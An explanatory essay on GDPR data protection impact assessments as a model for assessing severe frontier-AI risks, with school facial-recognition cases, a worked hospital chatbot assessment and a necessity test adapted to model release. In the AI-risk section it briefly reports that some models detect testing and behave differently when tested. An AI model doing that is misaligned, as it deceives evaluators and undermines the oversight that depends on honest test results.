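# Data protection impact assessments as a template for assessing severe AI risks

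## What is a data protection impact assessment, and why compare it with AI risk assessment?

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment that European law requires of an organisation before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The organisation describes its plans, assesses whether they are necessary, and works out how they could harm people and how to prevent that harm. If the risk stays high despite the planned safeguards, it must consult a public regulator before it starts. The duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The United Kingdom has its own version, the UK GDPR.

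Governments face a similar problem with the most capable AI models. They want companies to assess a model's dangers before releasing it, but the companies know far more about their models than any regulator does. The DPIA is a working example of a legal duty to assess risks before acting, and lawmakers could learn from its strengths and failures when writing such a duty for AI.

### A school canteen and the parts of a DPIA

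In March 2023 Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, England, began taking canteen payments by facial recognition. The school has around 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18 and had used fingerprints for payments since 2016. It sent parents a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, and treated silence as consent. It did not consult parents, pupils or its data protection officer, the specialist who advises an organisation on data law. The school did not write a DPIA until November 2023, eight months after the facial recognition started.

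The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reprimanded the school the following July. Consent requires an affirmative act, so the opt-out slip had no legal value, and most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. In its *Reprimand* (2024), the ICO said it believed the officer's advice would have exposed many of these problems beforehand.

A data protection impact assessment is required when processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 of the GDPR names three cases: automated profiling that leads to serious decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators, which the law calls supervisory authorities, publish longer lists. The school met the ICO's criteria because it used a new technology to process children's biometric data. The school,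 not the company that supplied the system, had to carry out the assessment because it was the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

The written assessment must then describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, assess the risks, and set out safeguards. The school's late DPIA was weak on necessity and proportionality. The ICO recommended a more thorough look at whether cashless catering justified the intrusion at all, and at the risk of bias. The last part, prior consultation under Article 36, applies when the risk left after safeguards (the residual risk) is still high.

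The notes to the ICO's *Essex school reprimanded after using facial recognition technology for canteen payments* (2024) describe a DPIA as a way to reduce risk and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, so completing one does not guarantee safety. Skipping a required DPIA can bring a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the Essex school received a reprimand.

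### From privacy practice to legal duty

The DPIA developed from the privacy impact assessment (PIA), which emerged mainly in English-speaking countries. Clarke (2009) traces the PIA to technology assessment, which an office of the US Congress carried out from 1972 to 1995, and to the environmental impact statement, which the United States made compulsory for major projects in 1970.

People affected by large projects grew cynical about environmental impact statements, the precedent for data protection impact assessments, because the law required only a document, and developers could write one that glossed over the damage. Practitioners responded by shifting the emphasis from the document to the process around it, including publication, public consultation and review.

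Privacy specialists took up the idea slowly. In 1977 a US study commission complained that American privacy law offered no way to ask whether a given record-keeping system should "exist at all". The term "privacy impact assessment" came into common use only in the mid-1990s, when privacy commissioners and a few academics in Canada, New Zealand and Australia developed the method. The UK's first guidelines date from the end of 2007, according to *The Emergence of Privacy Impact Assessments* (Tancock, Pearson and Charlesworth, 2010).

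Most early privacy impact assessments (PIAs) were voluntary. *Data protection impact assessments* (Binns 2017) describes them as purely voluntary, but Clarke records exceptions. In 1998, Ontario made a completed PIA a condition of cabinet approval for government technology projects. Alberta legally required PIAs from public health bodies in 1999, and British Columbia required them from its public agencies in 2002. Mandatory assessments were not always good. Clarke dismissed British Columbia's as little more than checks of compliance with the province's own statute, and he criticized those of US federal agencies more harshly. He also warned that requiring an assessment for every project tends to produce form-filling, which is a reason to require them only for risky projects.

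In continental Europe, the DPIA's forerunner was "prior checking". A 1995 directive required member states to have risky processing examined before it began, and about 17 of them wrote this into law, though unevenly. The GDPR, which the EU concluded in April 2016, made the DPIA a general duty for public bodies and private companies. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) treats the DPIA as a specifically European, legally required type of PIA. It also cautions readers of older research that assessments from before the GDPR used their own criteria for what to examine, and did not necessarily consider people's rights and freedoms in general.

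DPIA practice is not yet settled. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, adopted a common template. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), organisations do not have to use the template and may keep their preferred method of risk analysis.

### Regulating a company's own risk management

That freedom of method is deliberate. Binns argues that the GDPR's DPIA regime is best understood as "meta-regulation", in which the state requires a company to run its own process for finding and reducing risks, and supervises that process, but does not prescribe particular safety measures or results. Earlier writers had classified impact assessments as self-regulation, command-and-control (the state gives orders and punishes disobedience) or a mixture of the two. The GDPR has no rule about cameras in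 canteens, for example, but it required the school to think through the cameras' effects, write down its reasoning and be ready to show it to the ICO.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends a closely related approach for AI, called "management-based regulation". A company would have to write a plan for identifying its risks, follow it, document changes and keep it up to date, and regulators or outside auditors could inspect the results. Coglianese and Crum argue that a fixed rule works when the regulator knows the hazard and the right response to it, but that AI systems differ too much from one another and change too fast for this. For example, a ban on racial variables does little good if a model picks up the same discrimination from postal codes.

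There is some evidence from other industries that the approach can work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in US states that required companies to plan for pollution prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators required food safety plans. They add that good results are never guaranteed. These harms occur often enough for researchers to measure whether the planning helped, which they can't do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

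Licensing is the main alternative. Bronstein (2022) contrasts the GDPR, which generally lets processing begin without official approval, with South Africa's data protection law, which often requires the regulator's permission first. Bronstein worries that under the South African model, a regulator with few staff may receive more applications than it can handle. On this account, the European model relies on records that regulators can check and on very large fines. The two models overlap, however, since Article 36 of the GDPR lets member states require prior authorisation for some tasks in the public interest.

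The weakness of meta-regulation is that companies can use its cooperative arrangements to shape the rules that bind them. Bronstein relays a warning from the scholars Edelman and Talesh that businesses have done this, with especially bad consequences in the 2008 financial crisis.

### Frontier models and severe risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Its provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own work or product.

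A severe AI risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from a model, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over the model. An emergent harm comes from a capability, behaviour or use that nobody foresaw when the provider assessed the model. Some severe harms are not emergent. For example, providers can foresee that someone might seek a model's help with a biological weapon, and can test whether the model would give it. Not all emergent harms are severe, but those that are severe are the hardest for any assessment to address.

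Governments take these risks seriously enough that those at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated a recurring scientific review. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is part of that series. According to AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), criminals are using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity contest in 2025. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, which weakens the evidence for any assessment made before release.

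Assessing risk before release matters because some damage cannot be undone afterwards. Bronstein notes that states tend to reserve prior approval for activities with systemic risks or risks of "deep regret", such as risks to life. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes stepping in even earlier, before the provider trains the model. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need approval, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. According to the paper, sharing an assessment would add almost no burden, because companies already assess risk when they plan a run. That is plausible for the paperwork, but giving a regulator the power to refuse would be a much bigger change.

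Assessment before release is also only part of what is usually recommended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) pairs it with monitoring after release, to compare what happens in the world with the earlier analysis and to look for new risks.

### The case for and against the comparison

The DPIA is already legally binding and carried out before the activity it assesses, two features that advocates of frontier AI assessment want. It has also applied across industries for eight years. Whether a DPIA is required depends on risk, not on a list of sectors, so the same legal article covers a canteen, a hospital database and an AI product, even when its drafters never considered the technology involved.

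There is also some evidence of how DPIAs have worked, although it is thin. Iwaya and colleagues searched the scientific literature in November 2023 for work on privacy and data protection impact assessments in practice. They found 45 studies, of which only four were quantitative, and they judged many of the qualitative ones methodologically weak. These studies are not enough to settle whether DPIAs reduce harm. Regulators' decisions add detailed accounts, which the studies lack, of how particular organisations went wrong.

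Lawmakers are likely to borrow from the GDPR in any case, so it is better to understand what they would be copying. In *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024) expect the GDPR to influence the direction of AI policy, and note that AI already depends heavily on it because AI uses so much data. But their paper compares the GDPR with the draft EU AI Act in general. Hardly anyone has compared DPIAs with assessments of catastrophic risk, so conclusions about that comparison are mostly inferences.

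The case against is just as substantial. The DPIA's trigger refers to risks to "natural persons", and Iwaya and colleagues stress that these include risks to fundamental rights well beyond data protection. But the required risk assessment concerns the rights and freedoms of "data subjects", the people whose data the organisation uses. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may have no data in the model. The duty to carry out a DPIA also falls on the wrong party for assessing severe AI risks. In the Essex case the school, not its supplier, had to assess the system, but the dangers of a frontier model arise largely from choices the provider makes before any deployer is involved.

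DPIAs also deal mostly with familiar kinds of harm. A school can look up what might go wrong with children's biometric data, because regulators have seen invalid consent and biased systems before. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier models. Wolff and colleagues call the challenges of AI regulation much more complex, broader and more uncertain than those of the GDPR, and the history of the AI Act supports this view. In early 2023, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the Act told Reuters that it would not cover generative AI in depth. By December, a year after ChatGPT's release, negotiators had agreed on extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

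The school could also correct its mistakes in the canteen. It wrote its DPIA eight months late and asked the pupils for proper consent, and the ICO welcomed both steps. Regulators can tolerate many late or careless assessments if organisations can repair most of the damage, but they must be stricter where a single failure might kill a great many people.

The deepest disagreement is over whether companies know enough about their own risks for meta-regulation to work. Meta-regulation makes sense because the company understands its operations better than the regulator does, and Bronstein cites the regulation scholars Black and Murray, who see little evidence that regulators can evaluate all the uses of AI in their fields. But when a harm is emergent, the company does not understand it either. Coglianese and Crum see this difficulty as a reason to use meta-regulation, because forcing companies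 to search for ill-defined or hidden harms may be the only practical option. They are probably right that the search is worth requiring, but a company that finds nothing may still have an unsafe model, and a regulator who reads the assessment may have no independent way to tell.

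## How is a DPIA carried out, step by step?

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot on its website to triage patients, or judge how urgently each one needs care. People would type in their symptoms, and the chatbot would tell them to come to the emergency department, see a family doctor or stay at home. A supplier's language model would write the replies. The hospital expects 40,000 conversations a year and wants to save a summary of each in the patient's medical record. The hospital and its numbers are fictional, but it would have to follow the same steps as any real controller under Article 35 of the GDPR.

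### Screening for high risk

The hospital must first work out whether the nature, scope, context and purposes of its plans are likely to put people at high risk. If so, it needs a DPIA. The European Parliament and Council did not define "high risk", but they singled out new technologies as a reason for concern and named three cases in Article 35(3) that require a DPIA. One is the large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health data, political opinions or criminal records. The hospital needs a DPIA on that ground alone, because the chatbot would collect health data from tens of thousands of people.

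The three named cases are only examples. Each supervisory authority adds its own list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish another of processing that does not. The list from France's authority, CNIL, includes whistleblowing hotlines and apps that collect users' locations on a large scale (Hunton, *CNIL publishes DPIA guidelines*). The British list covers online advertising and tracking across websites and devices (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*). The national drafts differed enough that the EDPB issued 22 opinions on them in September 2018. It asked some authorities to add entries and others to remove those for processing that did not pose a high risk.

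For processing that appears on no list, organisations can use the nine criteria for recognising high-risk processing in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), often known as WP248. The Working Party was the body of EU regulators that preceded the EDPB, which endorsed the guidelines on its first day.

| Criterion | Does the triage chatbot meet it? |
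|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring of people, including prediction | Yes: it predicts how ill someone is |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Arguably: people may go without care because of its advice |
| Systematic monitoring | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes: symptoms are health data |
| Large scale | Yes: 40,000 conversations a year |
| Matching or combining datasets | No: it uses only what the patient types |
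| Vulnerable people | Yes: patients |
| Innovative technology | Yes: a language model |
| Processing that stops people from exercising a right or using a service | No: patients can still phone or walk in |

As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two of the criteria needs a DPIA. The chatbot meets five, perhaps six. The Working Party accepted that a single criterion can be enough, but one of its examples meets two and still doesn't need a DPIA. An individual doctor's patient records involve sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the GDPR's preamble makes an allowance for such small practices.

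The criteria apply regardless of the safeguards an organisation plans. The hospital can't skip the DPIA by promising to encrypt everything, because part of the DPIA is assessing whether encryption is enough. A law on frontier models would probably need the same rule, or providers could avoid an assessment by asserting that their safeguards work.

An organisation that meets the criteria but considers the risk low must write down its reasons for not doing a DPIA, along with its data protection officer's views. In unclear cases, the Working Party recommends doing a DPIA.

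A single DPIA can sometimes cover several sites or organisations. A railway operator may use one DPIA for the cameras in all its stations, and several hospitals planning the same chatbot could share one. The chatbot's supplier could also write a DPIA for its product, which the hospitals could draw on, but each hospital would still have to assess its own use.

How much the supplier must help depends on its role. If it runs the chatbot on its own servers on the hospital's behalf, it is a "processor" and must help with the assessment, using the information available to it. For companies that just sell a product, the Working Party wrote only that they "should share useful information", without giving away secrets or security weaknesses. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a hospital has little way of finding out for itself how the supplier trained the model or where it tends to fail.

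### The four required parts

The hospital should start the DPIA as early as it can, even if it has not settled every detail, and return to earlier steps as the design changes. Article 35(7) lists the minimum contents.

The document opens with a systematic description of the processing and its purposes. The hospital lists the data it will collect, who will receive them, how long it will keep them, and the hardware, software and people involved. A reader should be able to follow a patient's words from their phone to the supplier's servers and on to the medical record.

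The hospital then assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. It might have to explain why it needs a chatbot when it could put more nurses on the telephone line. This step also covers basic legal requirements, such as having a lawful ground for using the data and collecting no more than the purpose requires. CNIL's *PIA, methodology* (2015) describes the fundamental principles as "non-negotiable", however severe or likely the risks, so a low risk score can't make up for the lack of a lawful ground.

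The hospital then assesses the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it uses. The Working Party defines a risk as a scenario that describes an event and its consequences, with an estimate of how severe and how likely it is. The rights are mainly privacy and data protection, but they can include free speech, free movement and protection from discrimination.

The hospital has to consider all this from the patients' side, because a DPIA is about harm to other people. Ordinary information security concentrates on harm to the organisation itself, such as lost business or the cost of repairs. The Working Party adds that controllers cannot escape their responsibility by taking out insurance.

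The last required part is the hospital's plan for dealing with the risks and for demonstrating that it complies with the GDPR.

Older guidance on identifying risks concentrates on data security. The Working Party's checklist names illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to data and the disappearance of data, and the risk table in CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018) has rows for only these three. A hospital that filled in only those rows would miss the most dangerous way its chatbot could fail, by reading a patient's symptoms correctly and giving the wrong advice.

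Newer guidance is broader. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) separates risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed" from those caused by malfunctions, mistakes and attacks. Bad advice from a chatbot can fall into either category. A language model that misjudges a few patients in every thousand may be performing as its makers expected, while one that deteriorates after a faulty update is malfunctioning. The distinction still helps, because the hospital has to consider what could go wrong even when the chatbot works as designed.

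### Scoring the risks

The GDPR does not prescribe a scoring method. According to the EDPB's explainer, organisations often use scales of two to five levels. These scales are ordinal, meaning that they rank risks, but a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) provides a widely applicable scale with four levels each for severity and likelihood. It uses the theft of paper documents to illustrate the likelihood levels.

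| Level | Severity: effect on people | Likelihood: could someone steal the papers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most a few inconveniences, which they overcome without any problem | Does not seem possible: the room has a badge reader and an access code |
| 2. Limited | Significant inconveniences, which they overcome despite a few difficulties | Seems difficult: the room has a badge reader |
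| 3. Significant | Significant consequences, which they overcome with real and serious difficulties | Seems possible: visitors must check in at reception to reach the offices |
| 4. Maximum | Significant or even irreversible consequences, which they may not overcome | Seems extremely easy: the papers are in the public lobby |

CNIL gives examples of physical, material and moral harm at each level of severity. Long-term harm to health from improper care is level 3, and death is level 4. Surprisingly, CNIL places a disability resulting from lack of care at level 2, as a "minor but real harm". It warns that the right level can vary greatly with context.

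An organisation can also adjust its scores. It may raise the severity score if the data easily identify people or if many recipients hold the data, and the likelihood score if the system is open to the internet.

CNIL plots the likelihood and severity scores on a four-by-four grid. The EDPB's explainer describes the more usual calculation, which multiplies them to give the risk. The fictional hospital multiplies CNIL's levels, so its scores run from 1 to 16. It sets its own thresholds in advance, treating 9 or more as high, 6 to 8 as medium and 4 or less as low.

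| Risk to patients | Before (severity × likelihood) | Additional safeguard | After (severity × likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tells someone with an emergency to stay at home | 4 × 3 = 12 | A nurse checks every "stay at home" answer within ten minutes | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| An outsider reads the conversations | 3 × 3 = 9 | The hospital strips out names and deletes conversations after 30 days | 2 × 2 = 4 |
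| A wrong summary enters the medical record | 3 × 2 = 6 | A nurse approves each summary | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| An outage wipes out conversations, and patients must start again | 1 × 3 = 3 | None | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The "before" scores measure what the EDPB calls inherent risk, which is the risk that exists with the measures the organisation had planned from the start. This hospital always intended to encrypt the chatbot's conversations, so its "before" scores already take encryption into account. Residual risk is what remains after the organisation adds more measures to deal with the risks it found unacceptable.

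The likelihood of bad advice is the hardest number to choose. CNIL's scale measures how easily a source of risk, such as a thief or a hacker, could exploit a weakness, which doesn't fit a chatbot's own errors very well. The hospital therefore tests the chatbot on 1,000 old cases and finds that it would have sent home two people who needed emergency care. At 40,000 conversations a year, that rate would mean about 80 people, some of whom could die, so the hospital picks 3, though the rate alone might suggest a "limited" likelihood. Another hospital with the same test results might reasonably pick 2 or 4.

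The nurses' checks bring the likelihood down to 2, but the severity stays at 4, because a missed heart attack can still kill. The final score of 8 counts as medium under the hospital's own rule, which would allow the hospital to go ahead.

The regulators' guidance supports the opposite conclusion. The EDPB notes in its explainer that a risk may be unacceptable if its potential severity is very high, even when its likelihood is low. The Working Party's examples of unacceptable residual risk include consequences that people may not overcome, such as a threat to their lives. On this reading, the residual risk is still high, and Article 36 requires the hospital to consult its supervisory authority before starting. The hospital could instead redesign the chatbot to only collect symptoms, have a nurse decide what every patient should do, and then score the risks again.

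The fictional hospital itself decides to consult the regulator. If it had followed its own cut-off, it would not have sent the DPIA. A frontier AI law built the same way would let the provider largely decide whether to involve a regulator.

### Advice, signature and publication

If the hospital has a data protection officer, it must seek that officer's advice. The Working Party recommends that the DPIA include the advice and the hospital's response to it. It also suggests consulting independent specialists, such as lawyers, security experts and sociologists, where appropriate. The hospital may hire a consultant to write the whole document, but it remains accountable for the result.

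The duty to consult patients is weaker. Article 35(9) requires a controller to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, only "where appropriate", and the duty doesn't override the protection of commercial interests, public interests or security. The hospital could run a survey or talk to a patients' association. Asking patients to consent to the chatbot doesn't count as asking for their views.

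If the hospital goes against patients' views, the Working Party expects it to record why. The hospital may also decide not to ask patients at all if it documents a reason, such as protecting confidential business plans or avoiding disproportionate effort. A company releasing a secret new product could probably give either reason.

Regulators expect somebody senior to sign the DPIA, although Article 35 does not mention a signature. The EDPB's explainer calls for formal approval by a responsible official, such as the managing director or chief executive. In CNIL's template, the managing director signs a statement that the planned safeguards are acceptable given what is at stake. CNIL's sample statement, written for an internet-connected toy, has no wording for a director who wants to stop the project.

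The public usually doesn't see the finished document. The hospital must give the full DPIA to the supervisory authority if it consults the authority under Article 36 or if the authority asks for it, but it doesn't have to publish the DPIA. The Working Party encourages organisations to publish at least a summary, particularly when their plans affect the public, but accepts that this may be only a statement that a DPIA took place. Patients who read only that statement would know that the hospital had assessed the chatbot, but not that the chatbot might tell some of them to stay at home during a heart attack.

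### Reviews and fines

The assessment continues after launch. Article 35(11) requires the controller to check "where necessary", and at least when the risk changes, that the processing still matches the assessment. The Working Party's examples of relevant changes include new technology, a new purpose for the data, and a shift in society that makes an automated decision matter more. The hospital might need a review when the supplier releases a new version of its language model, or when staff discover that people are turning to the chatbot during mental health crises.

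The article sets no fixed interval between reviews. The Working Party describes the DPIA as a continual process and advises regular reassessment as good practice, but doesn't set a deadline. A hospital that pays little attention to how people use its chatbot could easily miss a change that should prompt a review.

An organisation risks a fine of up to €10 million, or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for failing to carry out a required DPIA, carrying it out incorrectly, or not consulting the supervisory authority when it should. Completing the paperwork does not always prevent a fine. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35.

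### The common European template

The EU had no common DPIA template until 2026. The EDPB adopted a draft on 10 March, published it on 14 April, and took comments until 9 June. By then the GDPR had applied for about eight years, a delay that some privacy professionals called "mind boggling", according to PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more*.

In the meantime, national authorities had filled the gap with their own guidance. An annex to the EDPB's explainer links to material from 17 of them. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* explains that inconsistent guidance was a particular problem for organisations working in several countries. *One template to rule them all*, from the law firm Reed Smith, similarly says that for years companies had not known which format would satisfy which authority.

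The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has seven parts. In the first, an overview, the organisation names the team responsible and ticks its reasons for doing a DPIA. The options include the Working Party's nine criteria. The organisation must also state what it left out of the assessment and why. This requirement would be useful for AI too, because a reader can otherwise mistake an untested danger for a small one.

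The next parts describe the processing and cover its legal basis, safeguards, necessity and proportionality. The organisation discusses whether each safeguard is effective and marks it as planned, partly implemented or implemented. According to the explainer, "implemented" means that the safeguard is working in the live system and that there is evidence it works as intended. The hospital's nurse checks would therefore probably count only as planned or partly implemented before launch.

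The risk section has separate tables for inherent and residual risk, much like the hospital's scores above, and a plan for monitoring the safeguards once the processing begins. The next part records the views of the data protection officer and the people affected. At the end of the form, the organisation chooses whether to abandon the processing, consult the supervisory authority, approve the processing, or approve it on stated conditions. Including abandonment as an option improves on sample wording that provides only for approval, although the organisation still makes the choice.

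Each organisation keeps its own method of risk analysis and decides how much risk it will accept, so two hospitals could correctly fill in the same form for the same chatbot and reach opposite decisions.

The EDPB's draft template was not yet final in the summer of 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Hayes Solicitors wrote after the consultation closed that the EDPB was reviewing the comments and would then adopt one. Every national authority is then supposed to start adopting the template, either as its only one or as a "meta-template" to which its own must conform, as the EDPB announced in April. Hayes Solicitors mentions concerns that the template doesn't suit every situation, and advises organisations in Ireland to keep using the Irish regulator's guidance alongside it.

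In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR to replace the national lists with EU-wide ones and introduce a common template and method for DPIAs. The EDPB would draft these, and the Commission would review them and make them binding through an implementing act, which sets detailed rules for applying an EU law. The proposal was still under negotiation during the template consultation in spring 2026, and Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* cautioned that the final regulation might not include these changes.

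## What does the necessity test ask, and can it be asked of a frontier model?

Article 35(7)(b) of the GDPR requires every DPIA to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate in relation to its purposes. Most of a DPIA is about making a plan safer, but this part can show that an organisation should drop the plan. The organisation has to state its purpose, show that the processing would achieve it and that nothing less intrusive would, and weigh the intrusion against the purpose.

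A plan to use facial recognition at two French high schools became a test of this rule. In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial at the entrances of one school in Nice and another in Marseille. According to Mélenchon's written question to the interior minister, *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, about a hundred volunteers out of some thousand pupils would take part. The council wanted to get pupils in faster and control who entered.

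CNIL read the finished DPIA and opposed the trial in October 2019. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019, in French) reported that CNIL found the system "neither necessary nor proportionate" for these aims. In February 2020, a court in Marseille annulled the council's decision. According to Hogan Lovells' *Facial recognition challenged by French administrative court*, the council had not shown that less intrusive means, such as badges, would fail to control the entrances. The court also rejected the pupils' consent because the schools seeking it had authority over them.

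### Necessity and proportionality

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, treats necessity and proportionality as two separate tests. Its proportionality guidelines (2019) build on its *Necessity Toolkit* (2017). It wrote this guidance for lawmakers, but the EDPB's explainer also refers controllers to it. A measure is necessary if it is effective and less intrusive than the other ways of reaching the same goal. It is proportionate if its disadvantages for people's rights do not outweigh its advantages. Necessity is tested first, and a measure that fails does not need to be tested for proportionality.

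A measure can be necessary and still disproportionate. Suppose a school wants to catch every pupil who uses a friend's badge to get in. Facial recognition may be the only method that works, so it could pass the necessity test. But if pupils lend each other badges only a few times a year, catching them hardly justifies scanning the faces of hundreds of children.

The Court of Justice of the EU has long applied both ideas. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock, it held that authorities must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, and that the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. In *Digital Rights* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications, holding that the directive was disproportionate because it went beyond what was strictly necessary.

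Courts often use "proportionality" for both tests, as that judgment suggests. Hogan Lovells describes the Marseille court's point about badges as one of proportionality, though under the EDPS's scheme it is a point about necessity.

In a one-page guide, the EDPS (2020) weighs the intrusion by its scope (how many people it affects), extent (which data it covers, and for how long) and intensity (how precisely the data reveal someone's private life). If the intrusion is disproportionate, safeguards such as collecting less data or setting an end date may make it proportionate.

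### A poor answer and a good one

The answers below are invented, for a school of 500 pupils that is considering facial recognition at its gate.

| Part of the test | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To modernise and secure access to the school. | To keep outsiders from slipping in between 7:45 and 8:00, when 500 pupils arrive. Staff found six outsiders in the building last year. |
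| Effectiveness | Facial recognition is a proven technology. | The supplier tested its system on adults. We do not know how often it would turn away our pupils or let in a stranger. |
| Less intrusive means | Pupils lose or lend badges, so badges are unsuitable. | We tried badges and a guard for 20 school days. Of 10,000 entries, 60 were by pupils without their own badge. The guard checked their names against a list, and staff found no outsiders. |
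| Balance | The gain in safety outweighs the limited effect on privacy, and we will encrypt the data. | Facial recognition might spare the guard three name checks a day. That does not justify collecting biometric data from 500 children. We will use badges. |

The poor answer could apply to almost any school and any gate, and it mentions badges only to dismiss them. The good answer makes claims a regulator could check, states what the school doesn't know, and ends the project. The EDPB's explainer calls for this kind of evidence about alternatives, and gives failure of a required test as a reason to abandon the processing.

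Keeping personal data secure does not make it necessary to collect. A school board in Skellefteå, Sweden, used facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. It kept the images on a computer with no internet connection, inside a locked cabinet. The Swedish regulator still fined the board about €20,000 in 2019, according to IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*. IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school* explains that the regulator found that teachers could take attendance in less intrusive ways, and that the board's risk assessment did not address proportionality.

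The board claimed that the system would save 17,280 hours of work a year, at ten minutes for each class register. That comes to more than 100,000 registers a year, so the claimed saving was for a far larger system than the one the board had tried.

### Models without a fixed purpose

The necessity test depends on another GDPR rule, purpose limitation. An organisation may collect personal data only for specific, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Without a fixed purpose, nobody can judge whether a measure goes further than it needs to.

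A narrow AI system has such a purpose. The fictional hospital's chatbot exists to triage patients, so the hospital can compare it with having more nurses answer the phone. The language model inside the chatbot is not limited to one purpose. Other customers, most of whom the provider has never met, might use the same model to draft contracts, repair software or study how viruses spread.

The GDPR can still apply to the provider's own use of personal data. Prystai's *DPIA considerations for dual-role AI providers* divides that use into creating the model and providing the service, in line with an EDPB opinion that distinguishes development from deployment. A provider can explain why it needs certain people's data for training, or why it keeps their conversations. But the purpose of "creating a general-purpose model" sets no limit on what the finished model may do. Usage policies don't set one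 either, because they forbid some uses and leave all the others open.

The test works better when applied to the provider's decisions instead of the model's purpose. A provider decides which capabilities to leave in a model, how people get access to it, and how fast to expand that access, and each decision has alternatives. The questions below adapt the GDPR's test to these decisions, replacing "less intrusive" with "less dangerous". They are not existing legal requirements.

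### Is this capability needed?

Suppose a model can give expert help with laboratory work on viruses. The provider would identify who needs that help, such as vaccine researchers, and for which tasks. It would then have them try those tasks with the full model and with a restricted version, trained either to refuse such requests or on data without the dangerous material. If they did almost as well with the restricted version, the provider would have no good reason to release the full one.

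If they did much worse, the provider could still give the capability to them alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which automated filters guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company exempts some trusted users from the filters. The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, similarly encourages providers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

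Many dangerous capabilities are much harder to separate from useful ones. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes working autonomously, planning far ahead and using software tools, which are among the main reasons to buy a frontier model. A model that finds security flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Providers may also discover a capability only after training, when they have already spent the money and have little incentive to call it unnecessary. The question is therefore most useful for narrow areas of knowledge that a provider can remove or restrict.

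### Is open release of the weights needed?

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and modify it, including by training it to stop refusing requests.

The less dangerous alternatives are easy to list here. The Code's examples include limiting access to vetted users, expanding access gradually and holding back the weights at first. For independent testers, the Code also mentions access on the provider's premises or through hardware the provider supplies.

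The provider would have to list the uses that need the weights. For example, a hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside server, and a researcher may want to study the model's internal workings. The provider would then check whether hosted, on-site or licensed access would be enough for those uses. If forty research groups need the weights, the provider has reason to give them to those groups but not to everybody. The provider should also measure how quickly a skilled team can remove the safeguards.

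This question suits the necessity test best, because the choice is clear and a mistake can't be undone. The Code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the responses to unacceptable risk, but nobody can recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

Some benefits require open release. A company that holds the weights doesn't have to worry that the provider will raise its prices or shut the model down. If a provider defines its purpose as letting anyone use the model without permission, restricted access by definition can't achieve that purpose, and the decision depends on proportionality.

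### Is this scale of release needed now?

A provider that wants to launch to everyone at once would have to show what people would lose by waiting. It could estimate how many customers need the model within the next three months, and how much worse they would do with the existing model. It would weigh that loss against what it could learn from a smaller release, and decide in advance which results would allow the next expansion.

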